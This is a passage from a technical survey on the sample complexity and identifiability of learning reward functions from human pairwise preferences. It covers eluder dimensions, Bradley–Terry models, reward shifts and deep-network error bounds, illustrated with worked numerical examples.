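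Wang and colleagues can reduce the number of human comparisons by rewriting a particular algorithm instead of treating it as a black box. For an algorithm that learns a model of the environment, the number falls from cubic to linear in the complexity of the reward class, but it then also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn. Another option is to fit the whole reward function first, as developers do for language models. Without good existing data, however, someone has to gather trajectories that cover the environment, which Wang and colleagues point out can be at least as hard as the reinforcement learning itself.

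They also show how to make any algorithm robust, even one with no known tolerance, by replacing each reward with a random value of +2H or −2H whose average equals the original reward. A small error then changes the probability of each value only slightly. If the algorithm needs C episodes, errors of up to 1/C at most triple its probability of failure. But putting g = 1/C into the theorem makes the number of comparisons grow with C², which is a factor of 100 million for an algorithm that needs 10,000 episodes.

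### When comparisons do not determine the best policy

Two impossibility results explain the conditions on the link function. The first applies when the analyst doesn't know the link function. Suppose an episode can end in state s₁, s₂ or s₃, and people prefer s₁ to s₂ 70% of the time, s₂ to s₃ 80% of the time and s₁ to s₃ 90.3% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another link function, which is linear up to a reward difference of 0.3 and less steep beyond it, fits them with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

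Now let the agent choose between a certain s₂ and a gamble that leads to s₁ with probability 0.61 and to s₃ with probability 0.39. The gamble is worth about −0.02 under the first set of rewards and +0.005 under the second, while s₂ is worth 0 under both. Even unlimited comparisons of the end states can't settle which action is better. (Wang and colleagues print the two probabilities the other way round, but then s₂ is better under both sets of rewards.)

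In the second result, people always choose the option with the higher reward, however small the difference. Their answers reveal the order s₁, s₂, s₃ but not how far apart the rewards are. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these answers, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between s₁ and s₃ is worse than s₂ in the first case and better in the second. The method needs some inconsistency in people's choices because it infers the size of a difference from how often they give the less common answer.

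The slope α can also be positive but tiny. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) gives 1/α for the Bradley–Terry model as 2 + e^H + e^(−H), where H is the most that rewards along a trajectory can add up to. This is about 5 for H = 1 and about 22,000 for H = 10. The number of comparisons depends on the square of 1/α, so it rises by a factor of about 19 million between H = 1 and H = 10. People pick the worse trajectory about once in 22,000 comparisons at a reward difference of 10 and about once in 8,100 at a difference of 9, so it takes many comparisons to tell the two differences apart. Wang and colleagues list the exponential growth as an open problem and conjecture that an analysis based on the slope near the actual reward differences could avoid it.

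### Preferences without an underlying reward

People's choices may not follow from any reward. Suppose they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No assignment of scores can reproduce this cycle, so "the policy with the highest reward" has no meaning. Wang and colleagues instead look for a von Neumann winner, a possibly randomised policy that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Here, choosing A, B and C with equal probability works. Against A, this policy wins 50% of the time when it picks A, 30% when it picks B and 70% when it picks C, which averages to 50%. The average is the same against B and C.

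A von Neumann winner always exists, but it can differ from the policy with the highest expected reward even when a reward underlies the preferences. For example, a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise has an expected reward of −1.1, which is worse than a safe action worth 0. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, the gamble wins about 66% of comparisons with the safe action. If transitions are deterministic and a reward underlies the preferences, the policy with the highest expected reward is a von Neumann winner.

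To find such a policy, Wang and colleagues turn the problem into a game between two players. Each player controls a separate copy of the environment and sees only that copy. When both episodes end, a person compares the two trajectories, and the player with the preferred trajectory wins. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching policy, and each player's policy is a von Neumann winner of the original problem.

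If people judge only the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end, each player can run an existing algorithm for rewards that an opponent may change between episodes. The preferred player receives a reward of 1 at the end and the other receives 0. This takes about S²AH³/ε² comparisons in small environments. When the environment is linear in d known features, it takes about d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, so halving the error requires 128 times as many comparisons. Unlike the interface, this method requires a comparison for every pair of episodes. For preferences that depend on the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues adapt a different algorithm, whose bound again involves an eluder dimension, here that of the class of possible preference functions.

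### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how long someone trying to identify the true function in a class can keep finding inputs whose values can't be predicted from earlier ones. For a tolerance ε, an input is independent of earlier inputs if two functions in the class have squared differences that sum to at most ε² on the earlier inputs but differ by more than ε on the new one. The eluder dimension at ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of those before it, using a single tolerance of at least ε throughout.

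Suppose a robot can move at speeds 1 to 6, and each candidate reward is 0 below some threshold speed and 1 from there upwards. A seventh candidate, the true one, is 0 at every speed. If the robot tries the speeds in increasing order, every trial is informative. After zeros at speeds 1, 2 and 3, for instance, the reward at speed 4 could still be 0 or 1. The eluder dimension is therefore 6. A learner that chose the order could rule out about half of the candidates with each trial and finish in three. The eluder dimension assumes the worst order, which is appropriate for the interface because the reinforcement learning algorithm decides which trajectories arise.

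For linear functions of d inputs, the eluder dimension is about d × log(R/ε), where R is the largest allowed size of the weight vector and ε is the tolerance. With ten inputs and an ordinary tolerance, that is a few dozen surprises. Some classes that are far from linear also have small dimensions. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows that the class of parity functions on d bits has dimension at most d, although writing these functions as increasing functions of linear combinations of features takes at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features.

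### Why neural networks are different

The dimension becomes enormous for even the simplest neural network. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs zero if the result is negative. Li, Foster and colleagues prove that the class of single ReLU units with d inputs has eluder dimension at least

(R/(4ε))^(d/2)

for inputs of length at most 1 and parameters of total size at most R. With R = 1 and ε = 0.025, this is 100,000 for 10 inputs and 10 billion for 20.

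The proof uses a large set of well-separated directions. For each direction u in the set, there is a unit whose output is ε at u and zero at all the others. A learner may therefore see zero at every direction but one and still not know the value at the last. The number of directions that fit in such a set grows exponentially with d. The argument needs many possible inputs, because the dimension can never exceed the number of inputs. In an environment with 50 state-action pairs, the dimension is at most 50, however large the reward network is.

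*Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2021) independently proved a similar bound. It also notes that leaky ReLU units, whose output is never flat, don't help once a network has two layers, because a few leaky units can reproduce an ordinary one. *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023) proposes a measure that never exceeds the eluder dimension, but the upper bound it gives for ReLU functions is still exponential in the number of inputs.

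If the dimension d is 100,000, the factor d² in Wang and colleagues' bound is 10 billion. The bound is then too large to be useful, but it does not prove that people would have to make that many comparisons. A small eluder dimension is sufficient for efficient learning, and several authors have found that the eluder dimension can greatly overstate the data a problem requires.

For ReLU units, however, some of the difficulty is real, and it arises even when the learner observes exact rewards. Dong and colleagues show that when the reward is a single ReLU unit, finding the best action can take a number of trials that grows exponentially with d. In one of their examples, the reward is zero except in a small region around an unknown direction. With 20 inputs and a cut-off at 0.9, a random direction lands in that region about once in 70 million tries. Every other trial returns zero reward, and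 a person comparing two such trials would see a tie, so the difficulty doesn't come from using preferences. The deep-network theorems in the previous section avoid this problem by assuming that the data, or a simulator, already cover the states and actions that matter.

The choice of algorithm can add to the difficulty. Many methods with eluder-type guarantees are optimistic: they act as if the most favourable explanation of the data were true. Dong and colleagues construct a case where the true reward is linear but the learner considers all two-layer networks of a certain width. An optimistic algorithm then keeps trying actions that could have high rewards but don't, and it needs exponentially many trials. They propose an alternative that looks only for a local maximum, a policy that small changes cannot noticeably improve. Its guarantee covers two-layer networks in one-step problems with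 observed, deterministic rewards. Extending it to preferences would require a separate proof.

### What other preference bounds assume

Most general results on learning from preferences while exploring depend on the eluder dimension or a closely related measure. In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first theoretical result for preference-based reinforcement learning with general function classes. They could not simply reuse methods based on the Bellman recursion, because the rewards are hidden and identifiable only up to shifts, and a preference may depend on the whole trajectory. When it does, the best action may depend on the whole history instead of only on the current state.

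Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and the preference function. It keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats and runs the pair of remaining policies whose outcome is most uncertain. Over K episodes, the regret is at most on the order of

√(d_P × H × K × log N_P) + √(d_T × K × log N_T)

where d_P and d_T are the eluder dimensions of the transition and preference classes and N_P and N_T are their covering numbers. Regret here is how far the best policy's chance of winning exceeds one half, summed over all the policies that the algorithm runs. For linear classes the bound is optimal up to logarithms and a factor of √H. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is computationally inefficient.

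Thompson sampling is a more practical way to explore. The learner draws one model at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that model, and updates its beliefs from the result. Wu and Sun use it to draw both a transition model and a reward function. They compare a trajectory from the newest policy with one from an older policy, and consult a person only when randomly drawn reward functions differ enough in how they compare the two. Their bound for nonlinear classes still requires small eluder dimensions, though under a more permissive version of the measure. For linear environments, they prove low regret for a separate algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

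In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) draw a Q-function directly. The Bellman recursion then gives the implied reward as the Q-value at one step minus the expected best Q-value at the next. This calculation requires the transition probabilities, which they treat as known in their main analysis. Their regret bound grows as √T over T episodes, provided the other factors stay moderate.

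That condition is demanding. Random draws can produce mixtures outside the original function class, so Feng and Fu enlarge the class to include them. They acknowledge that, even for a finite class, the logarithm of the enlarged class's size may grow in proportion to T. The regret bound would then also grow in proportion to T, so it would no longer guarantee that the policies improve. They leave open which other classes remain manageable after the enlargement.

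| Work | Complexity measure in the bound | What the classes must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | eluder dimensions of transitions and preferences | the true transition and preference functions |
| Wang and colleagues, interface | eluder dimension of rewards, plus whatever the standard algorithm requires | the true reward |
| Wu and Sun, Thompson sampling | eluder dimensions of transitions and rewards | a truth drawn from a known prior distribution |
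| Feng and Fu | Bellman eluder dimension, which measures errors in the recursion | every possible true Q-function, and the result of applying the recursion to any function in the enlarged class |

All four works assume some form of realizability, which deep networks usually satisfy only approximately. The interface allows little approximation error. If it has stored d labels and a network misses each one by the same amount, Step 4 discards the network unless that amount is at most ε₀/(2√d). For d = 100,000, the error on each label must be over 600 times smaller than the tolerance ε₀, even if the labels are perfect.

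### What the reduction can transfer

Wang and colleagues show that hidden rewards alone do not require a separate theory of exploration or planning. If a standard algorithm has a guarantee and tolerates small reward errors, their interface extends that guarantee to preferences, though it needs extra human comparisons. The algorithms they plug in have guarantees for small finite environments or for function classes with small eluder-type dimensions, but not for general deep networks.

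A developer could try to plug in fitted Q-iteration, for which Fan and colleagues proved a theorem covering deep networks with observed rewards. The combined guarantee would keep that theorem's assumptions that the data cover every policy the algorithm might reach and that each round finds the exact best fit. The developer would also have to show that fitted Q-iteration tolerates the interface's errors. A neural reward model would also need a useful limit on the number of comparisons, which the eluder dimension does not provide.

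## What does a comparison reveal about a reward?

Even unlimited comparisons may not contain enough information to find a good policy. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and people answer so many questions that the analyst knows every choice probability. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if such data are enough to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Whether the data are enough depends on which options people compare.

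### Shifts that comparisons cannot detect

Adding a constant k to every reward changes no preference. In an episode of H steps, it raises the value of every policy by kH, which makes the value estimates wrong but leaves the ranking of policies correct. If episodes vary in length, the ranking can also be wrong. With k = 1, the constant adds 5 to the total reward of a robot that reaches its goal in 5 steps and 50 to that of a robot that wanders for 50 steps.

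The ambiguity is much larger when people compare only actions in the same state. Let c(s) be any function of the state alone. Then

[r(s, a) + c(s)] − [r(s, b) + c(s)] = r(s, a) − r(s, b)

so an analyst can shift each state's rewards by a different amount and fit the comparisons equally well. As an example, a robot starts in the hall and acts for two steps. People compare the two actions available in each room by their immediate rewards, and the shift adds 0.5 to both rewards in the kitchen.

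| Room | Action | True reward | Shifted reward | Share of people choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | stay | 0.6 | 0.6 | 55% |
| Hall | go to the kitchen | 0.4 | 0.4 | 45% |
| Kitchen | clean | 0.7 | 1.2 | 67% |
| Kitchen | wait | 0 | 0.5 | 33% |

Under the true rewards, staying in the hall for both steps earns 1.2, and going to the kitchen to clean earns 1.1. Under the shifted rewards, staying in the hall still earns 1.2, but going to the kitchen earns 1.6. Both reward functions predict the last column exactly, so no number of same-room comparisons can show which plan is better.

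In general, the shift changes a policy's value by the expected sum of c(s) over the states that the policy visits. It does no harm if all policies visit the same states equally often, as they do in one-step problems. When a language model answers a single prompt, for example, its policy has no influence on the prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that a term that depends only on the prompt also leaves the best policy unchanged when training includes a divergence penalty. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the fine-tuned model times exp(r/τ), and the extra factor exp(c/τ) is the same for every response to the prompt. In a long conversation, the shift can again change which policy is best, because the model's first reply affects what the user writes next.

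Some state-dependent shifts are harmless even over many steps. Suppose each state s has a number Φ(s), called a potential, which is zero once the episode has ended, and the reward for moving from s to s′ is increased by Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(first state), which is the same for every policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward up to a shift of this kind, with Φ equal across starting states, apart from the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach.

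What a comparison reveals also depends on what people take into account. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the choices of an expert who plans ahead determine the reward up to a potential. If people in the hall judged "stay" and "go" by the total reward to follow, they would compare 1.2 with 1.1. Under the shifted rewards, they would compare 1.2 with 1.6, so the data would rule out the shifted rewards.

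### Supplying the missing information

Comparisons across states can reveal the shift directly. If people compare staying in the hall with cleaning the kitchen, the true rewards predict that cleaning wins 52% of the time, and the shifted rewards predict 65%. This remedy assumes that people can judge options from different states on one scale, and it requires comparisons that connect all the states. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that learned rewards can be compared only between items that training comparisons link. If people compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the model has no basis for scoring a poem against a program. In the experiments in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar.

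Another remedy is a reference option whose reward the analyst knows. In *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024, a later version of their 2023 paper), Li, Ji and colleagues use a reference with reward zero. They need only one for each step, because the pairs people compare can come from different states. If people compare only within states, every state needs its own reference action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) allows this, generalising Rust's economic model of engine replacement, which sets the reward of one action to zero. Skalse and colleagues instead let people compare trajectory fragments of any length, including an empty fragment, which serves as the reference because it earns zero by definition. Unlimited noisy comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible transition exactly.

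An analyst can also choose among equally good reward functions by convention, which Liu and colleagues call a normalization constraint. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives one option, making the rewards in each state sum to zero. The result is unique, but it is correct only if the true rewards obey the convention. In the robot example, the hall actions would get 0.1 and −0.1 and the kitchen actions 0.35 and −0.35. Staying would then earn 0.2 and the kitchen plan 0.25, which ranks them in the wrong order. Setting "go" and "wait" to zero also ranks them wrongly, because the true reward for going to the kitchen is 0.4.

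Numerical or graded labels fix the level of each response separately. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add two yes-or-no anchor labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. They model the perceived quality of each response as normally distributed across judgements, with its own mean and standard deviation. Comparisons alone can't fix the scale of this model, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all choice probabilities the same. The two anchor labels fix both level and scale. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1.

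The method assumes that a threshold means the same thing for every prompt. In Fang and colleagues' experiments with real preference data, the labels came from existing reward models or language-model judges, so the learned scale depends on those models.

Absolute labels can matter even in one-step problems, for instance when developers select training data from a pool of responses to many prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained reward models on ratings from 0 to 4 for four responses to each of 5,239 prompts. One version learned both the differences between responses to a prompt and the prompt's average rating, while another learned only the differences. They then used each version to select the top-scoring 30% of responses from a pool covering 1,123 new prompts.

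With a 1.7-billion-parameter network, the version that had learned the averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than the version without them. The version without them was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%), so choosing a model by within-prompt accuracy would have meant choosing the one that selected worse responses. A third version, trained on averages shuffled between prompts, selected responses rated 0.111 points lower than the first version's, so the benefit came from matching each prompt to its own average.

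### How much one comparison tells

When data are limited, the size of the reward gap determines how much each comparison tells about it. Let Δ = R(A) − R(B), let p be the Bradley–Terry probability that a person chooses A, and let y be 1 if the person does and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

As Δ grows, p increases at the rate p(1 − p), so the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to Δ is y − p. The variance of this derivative, p(1 − p), is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a quantity. After n comparisons of the same pair, the estimate of Δ has a standard error of about 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

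| True gap | Chance that the better option wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 88,000 |

Recorded rewards measure a large gap between two options as precisely as a small one. If each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 1, eight readings of each option give an estimate of the gap with a standard error of 0.5. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player's ability. The result does show who is better, which is enough for choosing between two replies, but the size of the gap matters when the agent must weigh a large gain at one step against small losses at several others.

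Pairs that are too similar also give little information. A reward model has to learn how the reward depends on the options' features, and comparing two options with the same features gives no information about that. Suppose the reward is w times a single feature, the true w is 1, and the two options differ by x in that feature. The information about w is then x² p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better option wins. This is 0.197 at x = 1, peaks at about 0.44 near x = 2.4, and falls to 0.0045 at x = 10. The most useful pair is therefore one where the better option wins about 92% of the time. Shen and colleagues apply the many-feature version of this calculation to the last layer of a neural reward model to choose which pairs people should label. In tests with two datasets and three language models, this method was among the best of the eight they tried.

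### Dependence on the reward range

The low information at large gaps puts an exponential factor into many theoretical bounds. A typical proof bounds the error in the predicted choice probability, then converts it into a reward error by dividing by the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, which is also p(1 − p). A probability error of 0.001 corresponds to a reward error of 0.004 at gap 0 and about 0.15 at gap 5. At gap 10, the same probability error is compatible with any gap above 6.9. If rewards span a range R, dividing by the smallest slope multiplies a worst-case bound by about e^R. For R = 10, this is the factor of 22,000 from the previous section.

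*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces this dependence by changing which responses people compare. Many systems compare the current policy's responses with the original model's. Once the policy has improved, its responses nearly always win, so the comparisons no longer show how to improve it further. Chen and colleagues' algorithm instead runs in about R stages, and the policy from each stage supplies the opposing responses in the next. When a response's reward is at most 1 higher than its opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in winning probability, so the exponential factor disappears.

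The total number of comparisons then grows as R⁷. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R exceeds about 22. The theorem covers one-step problems and assumes preference probabilities are linear in known features, although Chen and colleagues also extend it to more general classes. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter language model, their method won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, compared with 72.4% for a standard method without deliberate exploration.

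*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also replaces exponential dependence with polynomial dependence, but its regret grows faster than the usual √T, where T is the number of rounds. It grows as T^((τ+1)/(τ+2)), where τ is the weight of the divergence penalty, so τ = 1 gives T^(2/3). The paper conjectures that some faster growth of this kind is unavoidable.

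*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) keeps the √T rate and moves the exponential factor into a term that hardly grows with T. Its algorithm chooses both options together, favouring pairs with high estimated rewards and an uncertain difference in reward. As the algorithm learns, both options approach the best one, so the difference in reward approaches zero, where a comparison is most informative. This confirms Wang and colleagues' conjecture that the exponential growth is avoidable, at least for the main term in one-step problems.

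For a reward that is linear in d features, the regret is at most on the order of

2d√T + κd³

where κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope. The first term matches the best possible rate, which is why Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that preferences can be as statistically efficient as observed rewards. That conclusion applies to very long runs. With d = 10 and κ = 22,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term becomes the larger one only after about a trillion comparisons. Their theorem also covers general reward classes through a new version of the eluder dimension, but they calculate it only for linear and kernel models, not for deep networks. In multi-step problems, the regret bound in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still contains a factor of √κ, which is about 150 in this example.

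### When comparing helps

The cancellation that hides c(s) can help if c(s) is a nuisance. Suppose raters give bad responses 0 points and good ones 1, but add 3 points to every response to an easy prompt. The data contain nine good responses and one bad one to a hard prompt, and one good response and nine bad ones to an easy prompt. Good responses then average 1.3 points and bad ones 2.7. A model that predicts scores from the type of response alone would score bad responses higher, even with unlimited data in these proportions. Within each prompt, however, good responses always score 1 point higher.

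Lee and colleagues analyse this situation for data that contain numerical scores. They compare a pointwise method, which fits the scores, with a pairwise method, which fits the differences between scores of responses to the same prompt. In their setup, the true reward is a learnable function plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt. When the learner chooses from a finite list of functions, the prompt term adds an approximation error to the pointwise bound but not to the pairwise bound. In one case they construct, the pointwise method keeps choosing wrong actions with high probability, while the pairwise method's probability of any regret falls exponentially as the number of prompts grows.

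For linear models, neither the pairwise nor the pointwise method is always better. If 98% of the responses to each prompt are of one type, most pairs contain two responses of that type and give no information about the other. A pointwise method can still learn by comparing scores across prompts, provided that the part of the score that depends only on the prompt is small. In simulations with a 2% chance of the rarer type, the pointwise method had lower regret without this prompt term, but the pairwise method had lower regret once the term was large enough.

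Lee and colleagues also fitted linear models to a language model's internal representations of its responses, using 800 training prompts and scores from three existing reward models. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, the pairwise method chose better responses for all three reward models. With 512, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower.

These gains come from subtracting known scores, not from observing only which response won. A learner with scores can use either method or check one against the other, but a learner with only same-prompt preferences must use the pairwise method without knowing the size of each difference. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for Bradley–Terry data, and their theorems cover finite and linear classes, not deep networks.

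## How accurately can a deep network learn a reward from comparisons?

A deep reward network has to learn a whole function from pairs that people usually see only once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contrasts this with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times. That is over 26,000 comparisons per model, enough to estimate a separate score for each one. Reward-modelling data often contain only N/2 comparisons for N responses, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. For 1,000 responses, the data would contain 500 comparisons, and estimating separate scores would take at least about 7,000, ignoring constants.

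A network computes each response's score from the response's features, so the network's accuracy depends on how many features there are and how smoothly the reward varies with them.

### Fitting the network

Luo and colleagues analyse the simplest case. A state consists of d numbers, the agent has a fixed list of actions, and people choose between two actions in the same state. The network r̂ maximises the average log-likelihood of N such choices. Luo and colleagues make the actions' rewards in each state sum to zero, which fixes their level and does no harm in a one-step problem.

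The expected log-likelihood of r̂ falls short of the true reward's by at most

2 × (largest gap between any network's average log-likelihood on the sample and its expected value) + (shortfall of the best network in the class)

The first term, the estimation error, includes the gap twice because the fitted network may look better on the sample than it is, while the best network may look worse. The second term is the approximation error.

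Luo and colleagues balance the two by fixing the width and letting the depth D grow. Let β be the smoothness of the true reward (the earlier section on observed rewards called it α). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the estimation error is about D/√N and the approximation error about D^(−2β/d). They are equal when

D = N^(d/(2d+4β)), which gives an error of N^(−β/(d+2β))

The theorem's constants are very large. For β = 2, d = 10 and 16,384 comparisons, the network it requires is about a million units wide and 48,000 layers deep. The theorem is more useful for understanding how depth should grow with the data than for choosing the size of a particular network.

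A good likelihood does not guarantee an accurate reward, so the proof needs two more steps, each of which multiplies the bound. The first divides by the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood, which introduces the exponential dependence on the reward range from the previous section. The second multiplier depends on which pairs people compare. With ten actions, it is 4.5 if people compare every pair equally often, 9 if they compare each action only with one common alternative, and 92 if they compare only neighbours in a chain, because errors accumulate along the chain. If one action appears in only one comparison, the multiplier grows in proportion to N, and more data on the other actions doesn't help.

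The resulting bound on the squared reward error, summed over actions and averaged over states, shrinks as N^(−β/(d+2β)). For β = 2 and d = 10 this is N^(−1/7). The bound on the typical error is the square root, N^(−1/14), so halving it takes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 times as many comparisons. In regression on recorded rewards, the typical error shrinks as N^(−1/7), so halving it takes only 2⁷ = 128 times as much data.

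### Is the slower rate due to comparisons?

A later result suggests that it isn't. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, study a model in which each competitor's score is a personal constant plus a network's function of the circumstances. With n competitors and N comparisons, both parts have a typical error of at most about

N^(−β/(2β+d)) + √(n/N)

up to logarithms. The first term is the best possible rate for learning a smooth function from recorded values. For this model, then, replacing numbers with comparisons leaves the exponent unchanged. The 2025 proof bounds the worst fluctuation over every network in the class, including poor ones that maximum likelihood would never select, and this probably accounts for its slower rate.

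The faster rate requires the two options in a comparison to have independently drawn features that cover the whole feature space. Two responses to the same prompt don't satisfy this, because they share the prompt's features. The theorem also assumes the exact best fit, which the paper presents as a baseline for the best achievable accuracy, not as a guarantee about gradient training.

The 2026 model also shows how much better a method can perform than its theory guarantees. The data were 21,385 professional tennis matches among 389 players, with 66 features describing each match. On later matches, the model picked the winner 64.6% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a version with a linear function and 60.7% for a plain Bradley–Terry model. With d = 66 and β = 2, however, halving the bound's first error term would take 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, times as much data. Such bounds are even weaker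 for language models, whose internal representation of a response can contain thousands of numbers. Li, Ji and colleagues' reward-learning theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the reward depends on only a few underlying features.

### When people have clear preferences

An agent can choose well with an inaccurate reward, provided the best action is far enough ahead of the others. Luo and colleagues express this as a margin condition. For every action other than the best one, the share of states in which the best action beats it with a probability of less than 1/2 + t must be at most

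c × t^(α/(1−α))

where c is a constant and α, between 0 and 1, measures how rarely people are close to indifferent. If the agent always chooses the action that the network scores highest, the regret bound shrinks as

N^(−β/[(d+2β)(3−2α)])

The table applies this to β = 2 and d = 10, with c set so that the limit reaches 100% at t = 1/2.

| Margin α | States where the best action wins less than 55% of the time | Exponent of the regret bound | Data needed to halve the bound |
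|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | no limit | 1/21 | 2²¹, about 2.1 million times |
| 0.5 | at most 10% | 1/14 | 2¹⁴, or 16,384 times |
| 0.75 | at most 0.1% | 2/21 | about 1,450 times |
| 0.9 | at most one in a billion | 5/42 | about 340 times |
| approaching 1 | almost none | 1/7 | 2⁷, or 128 times |

The proof divides the states into close calls, where the best action leads by at most some amount η, and clear cases. A mistake in a close call between two actions costs at most η. A mistake in a clear case requires the network's errors to add up to more than η, and the share of states where this happens is at most proportional to (squared reward error)/η². The regret is therefore at most about

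η × (share of close calls) + (squared reward error)/η²

Raising η increases the first term and decreases the second. The margin condition makes near-ties rare, so η can be larger and the total smaller.

The figure of 2.1 million overstates the difficulty of learning without the margin condition. If the network picks the wrong action, its errors on that action and the best one must add up to at least the reward lost. The regret is therefore at most √2 times the typical reward error, and halving that bound takes 16,384 times the data, even without the margin condition. The published theorem improves on this simple argument only when α is above 1/2. If its proof used the same fact to limit the reward lost to mistakes in clear cases, 2 − α would replace 3 − 2α. Halving the bound at α = 1/2 would then take about 1,450 times the data.

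Values of α above 1/2 are hard to reconcile with a smooth reward. If the best action changes somewhere within a region that the states fill evenly, its lead must fall to zero at the border. The share of states with a lead below t is then at least proportional to t, which limits α to 1/2. A larger α is possible if one action is best everywhere, or if the states form separate clusters with no near-ties between them. Spam filtering might look like this if almost every message is obviously wanted or unwanted.

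Preferences can also be clear without being extreme. If the best action wins 80% of the time in every state, the margin condition holds for any α. The condition also holds if the best action wins 99.995% of the time, but the multiplier from the reward range is then about 22,000.

#### Two simulations

Luo and colleagues tested the theory on states made up of ten numbers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The two actions had opposite rewards, computed as a sine function of a weighted sum of transformed inputs. Every run used 16,384 comparisons for training, 8,192 for validation and 16,384 for testing.

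The first experiment varied the network's width from 4 to 4,096 and its depth from 3 to 13, and repeated each combination 50 times. Regret fell as the networks grew, then rose once they became too large. Many intermediate sizes came close to the lowest regret, so a developer could choose a good size without knowing exactly how smooth the reward is. The pattern was the same for Bradley–Terry and Thurstone choice models and for two more complicated reward functions.

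The second experiment used a network of depth 4 and width 64. In 10% to 80% of the training and validation pairs, the researchers replaced the true choice probability with a random one between 40% and 60%. As the share of altered pairs grew, regret on clean test data rose and varied more between runs.

This second result is consistent with the margin theory, but the margin may not be the cause. The altered answers no longer depended on the reward, so at the 80% level only about 3,300 of the training comparisons carried any information about it. Having less useful data would raise regret even if the margin had no effect. Both experiments kept the number of comparisons fixed, so they do not test the exponents in the table.

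### Choosing which pair to compare next

The bounds so far describe average accuracy on an existing dataset. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) lets the learner choose the pairs and bounds its error on each one. In every round, the learner receives a context, such as a user's request, and K options. It shows two options to a person, records the choice and retrains its network on all the choices so far. The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values.

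The first option in each pair is the one with the highest predicted reward. The second maximises

predicted reward + ν × σ(option, first option)

Here σ measures how poorly past comparisons cover the difference between the two options, and ν sets the weight on exploration. Suppose the first option has a predicted reward of 0.8. A second candidate has 0.7 with σ = 0.1, and a third has 0.5 with σ = 0.6. With ν = 1, their totals are 0.8 and 1.1, so the learner shows the third candidate. It probably has a lower reward, but the learner has little data on how it compares with the first option.

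To calculate σ, the algorithm takes the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights for each option, and subtracts one gradient from the other. If earlier pairs differed in the same direction, σ is small. For a typical setting of the penalty and a difference of standard size, σ starts at 1, falls to 0.5 after 30 comparisons in that direction and reaches 0.1 after 990. A second version of the algorithm draws a random reward for each option, with a spread of νσ, and shows the option with the highest draw.

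Verma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every pair of options in every round satisfies

|true reward difference − predicted difference| ≤ ν × σ + 2ε

where ε shrinks as the network gets wider. The bound is more specific than an average error: a developer could use it to find pairs of responses on which a reward model needs more human feedback.

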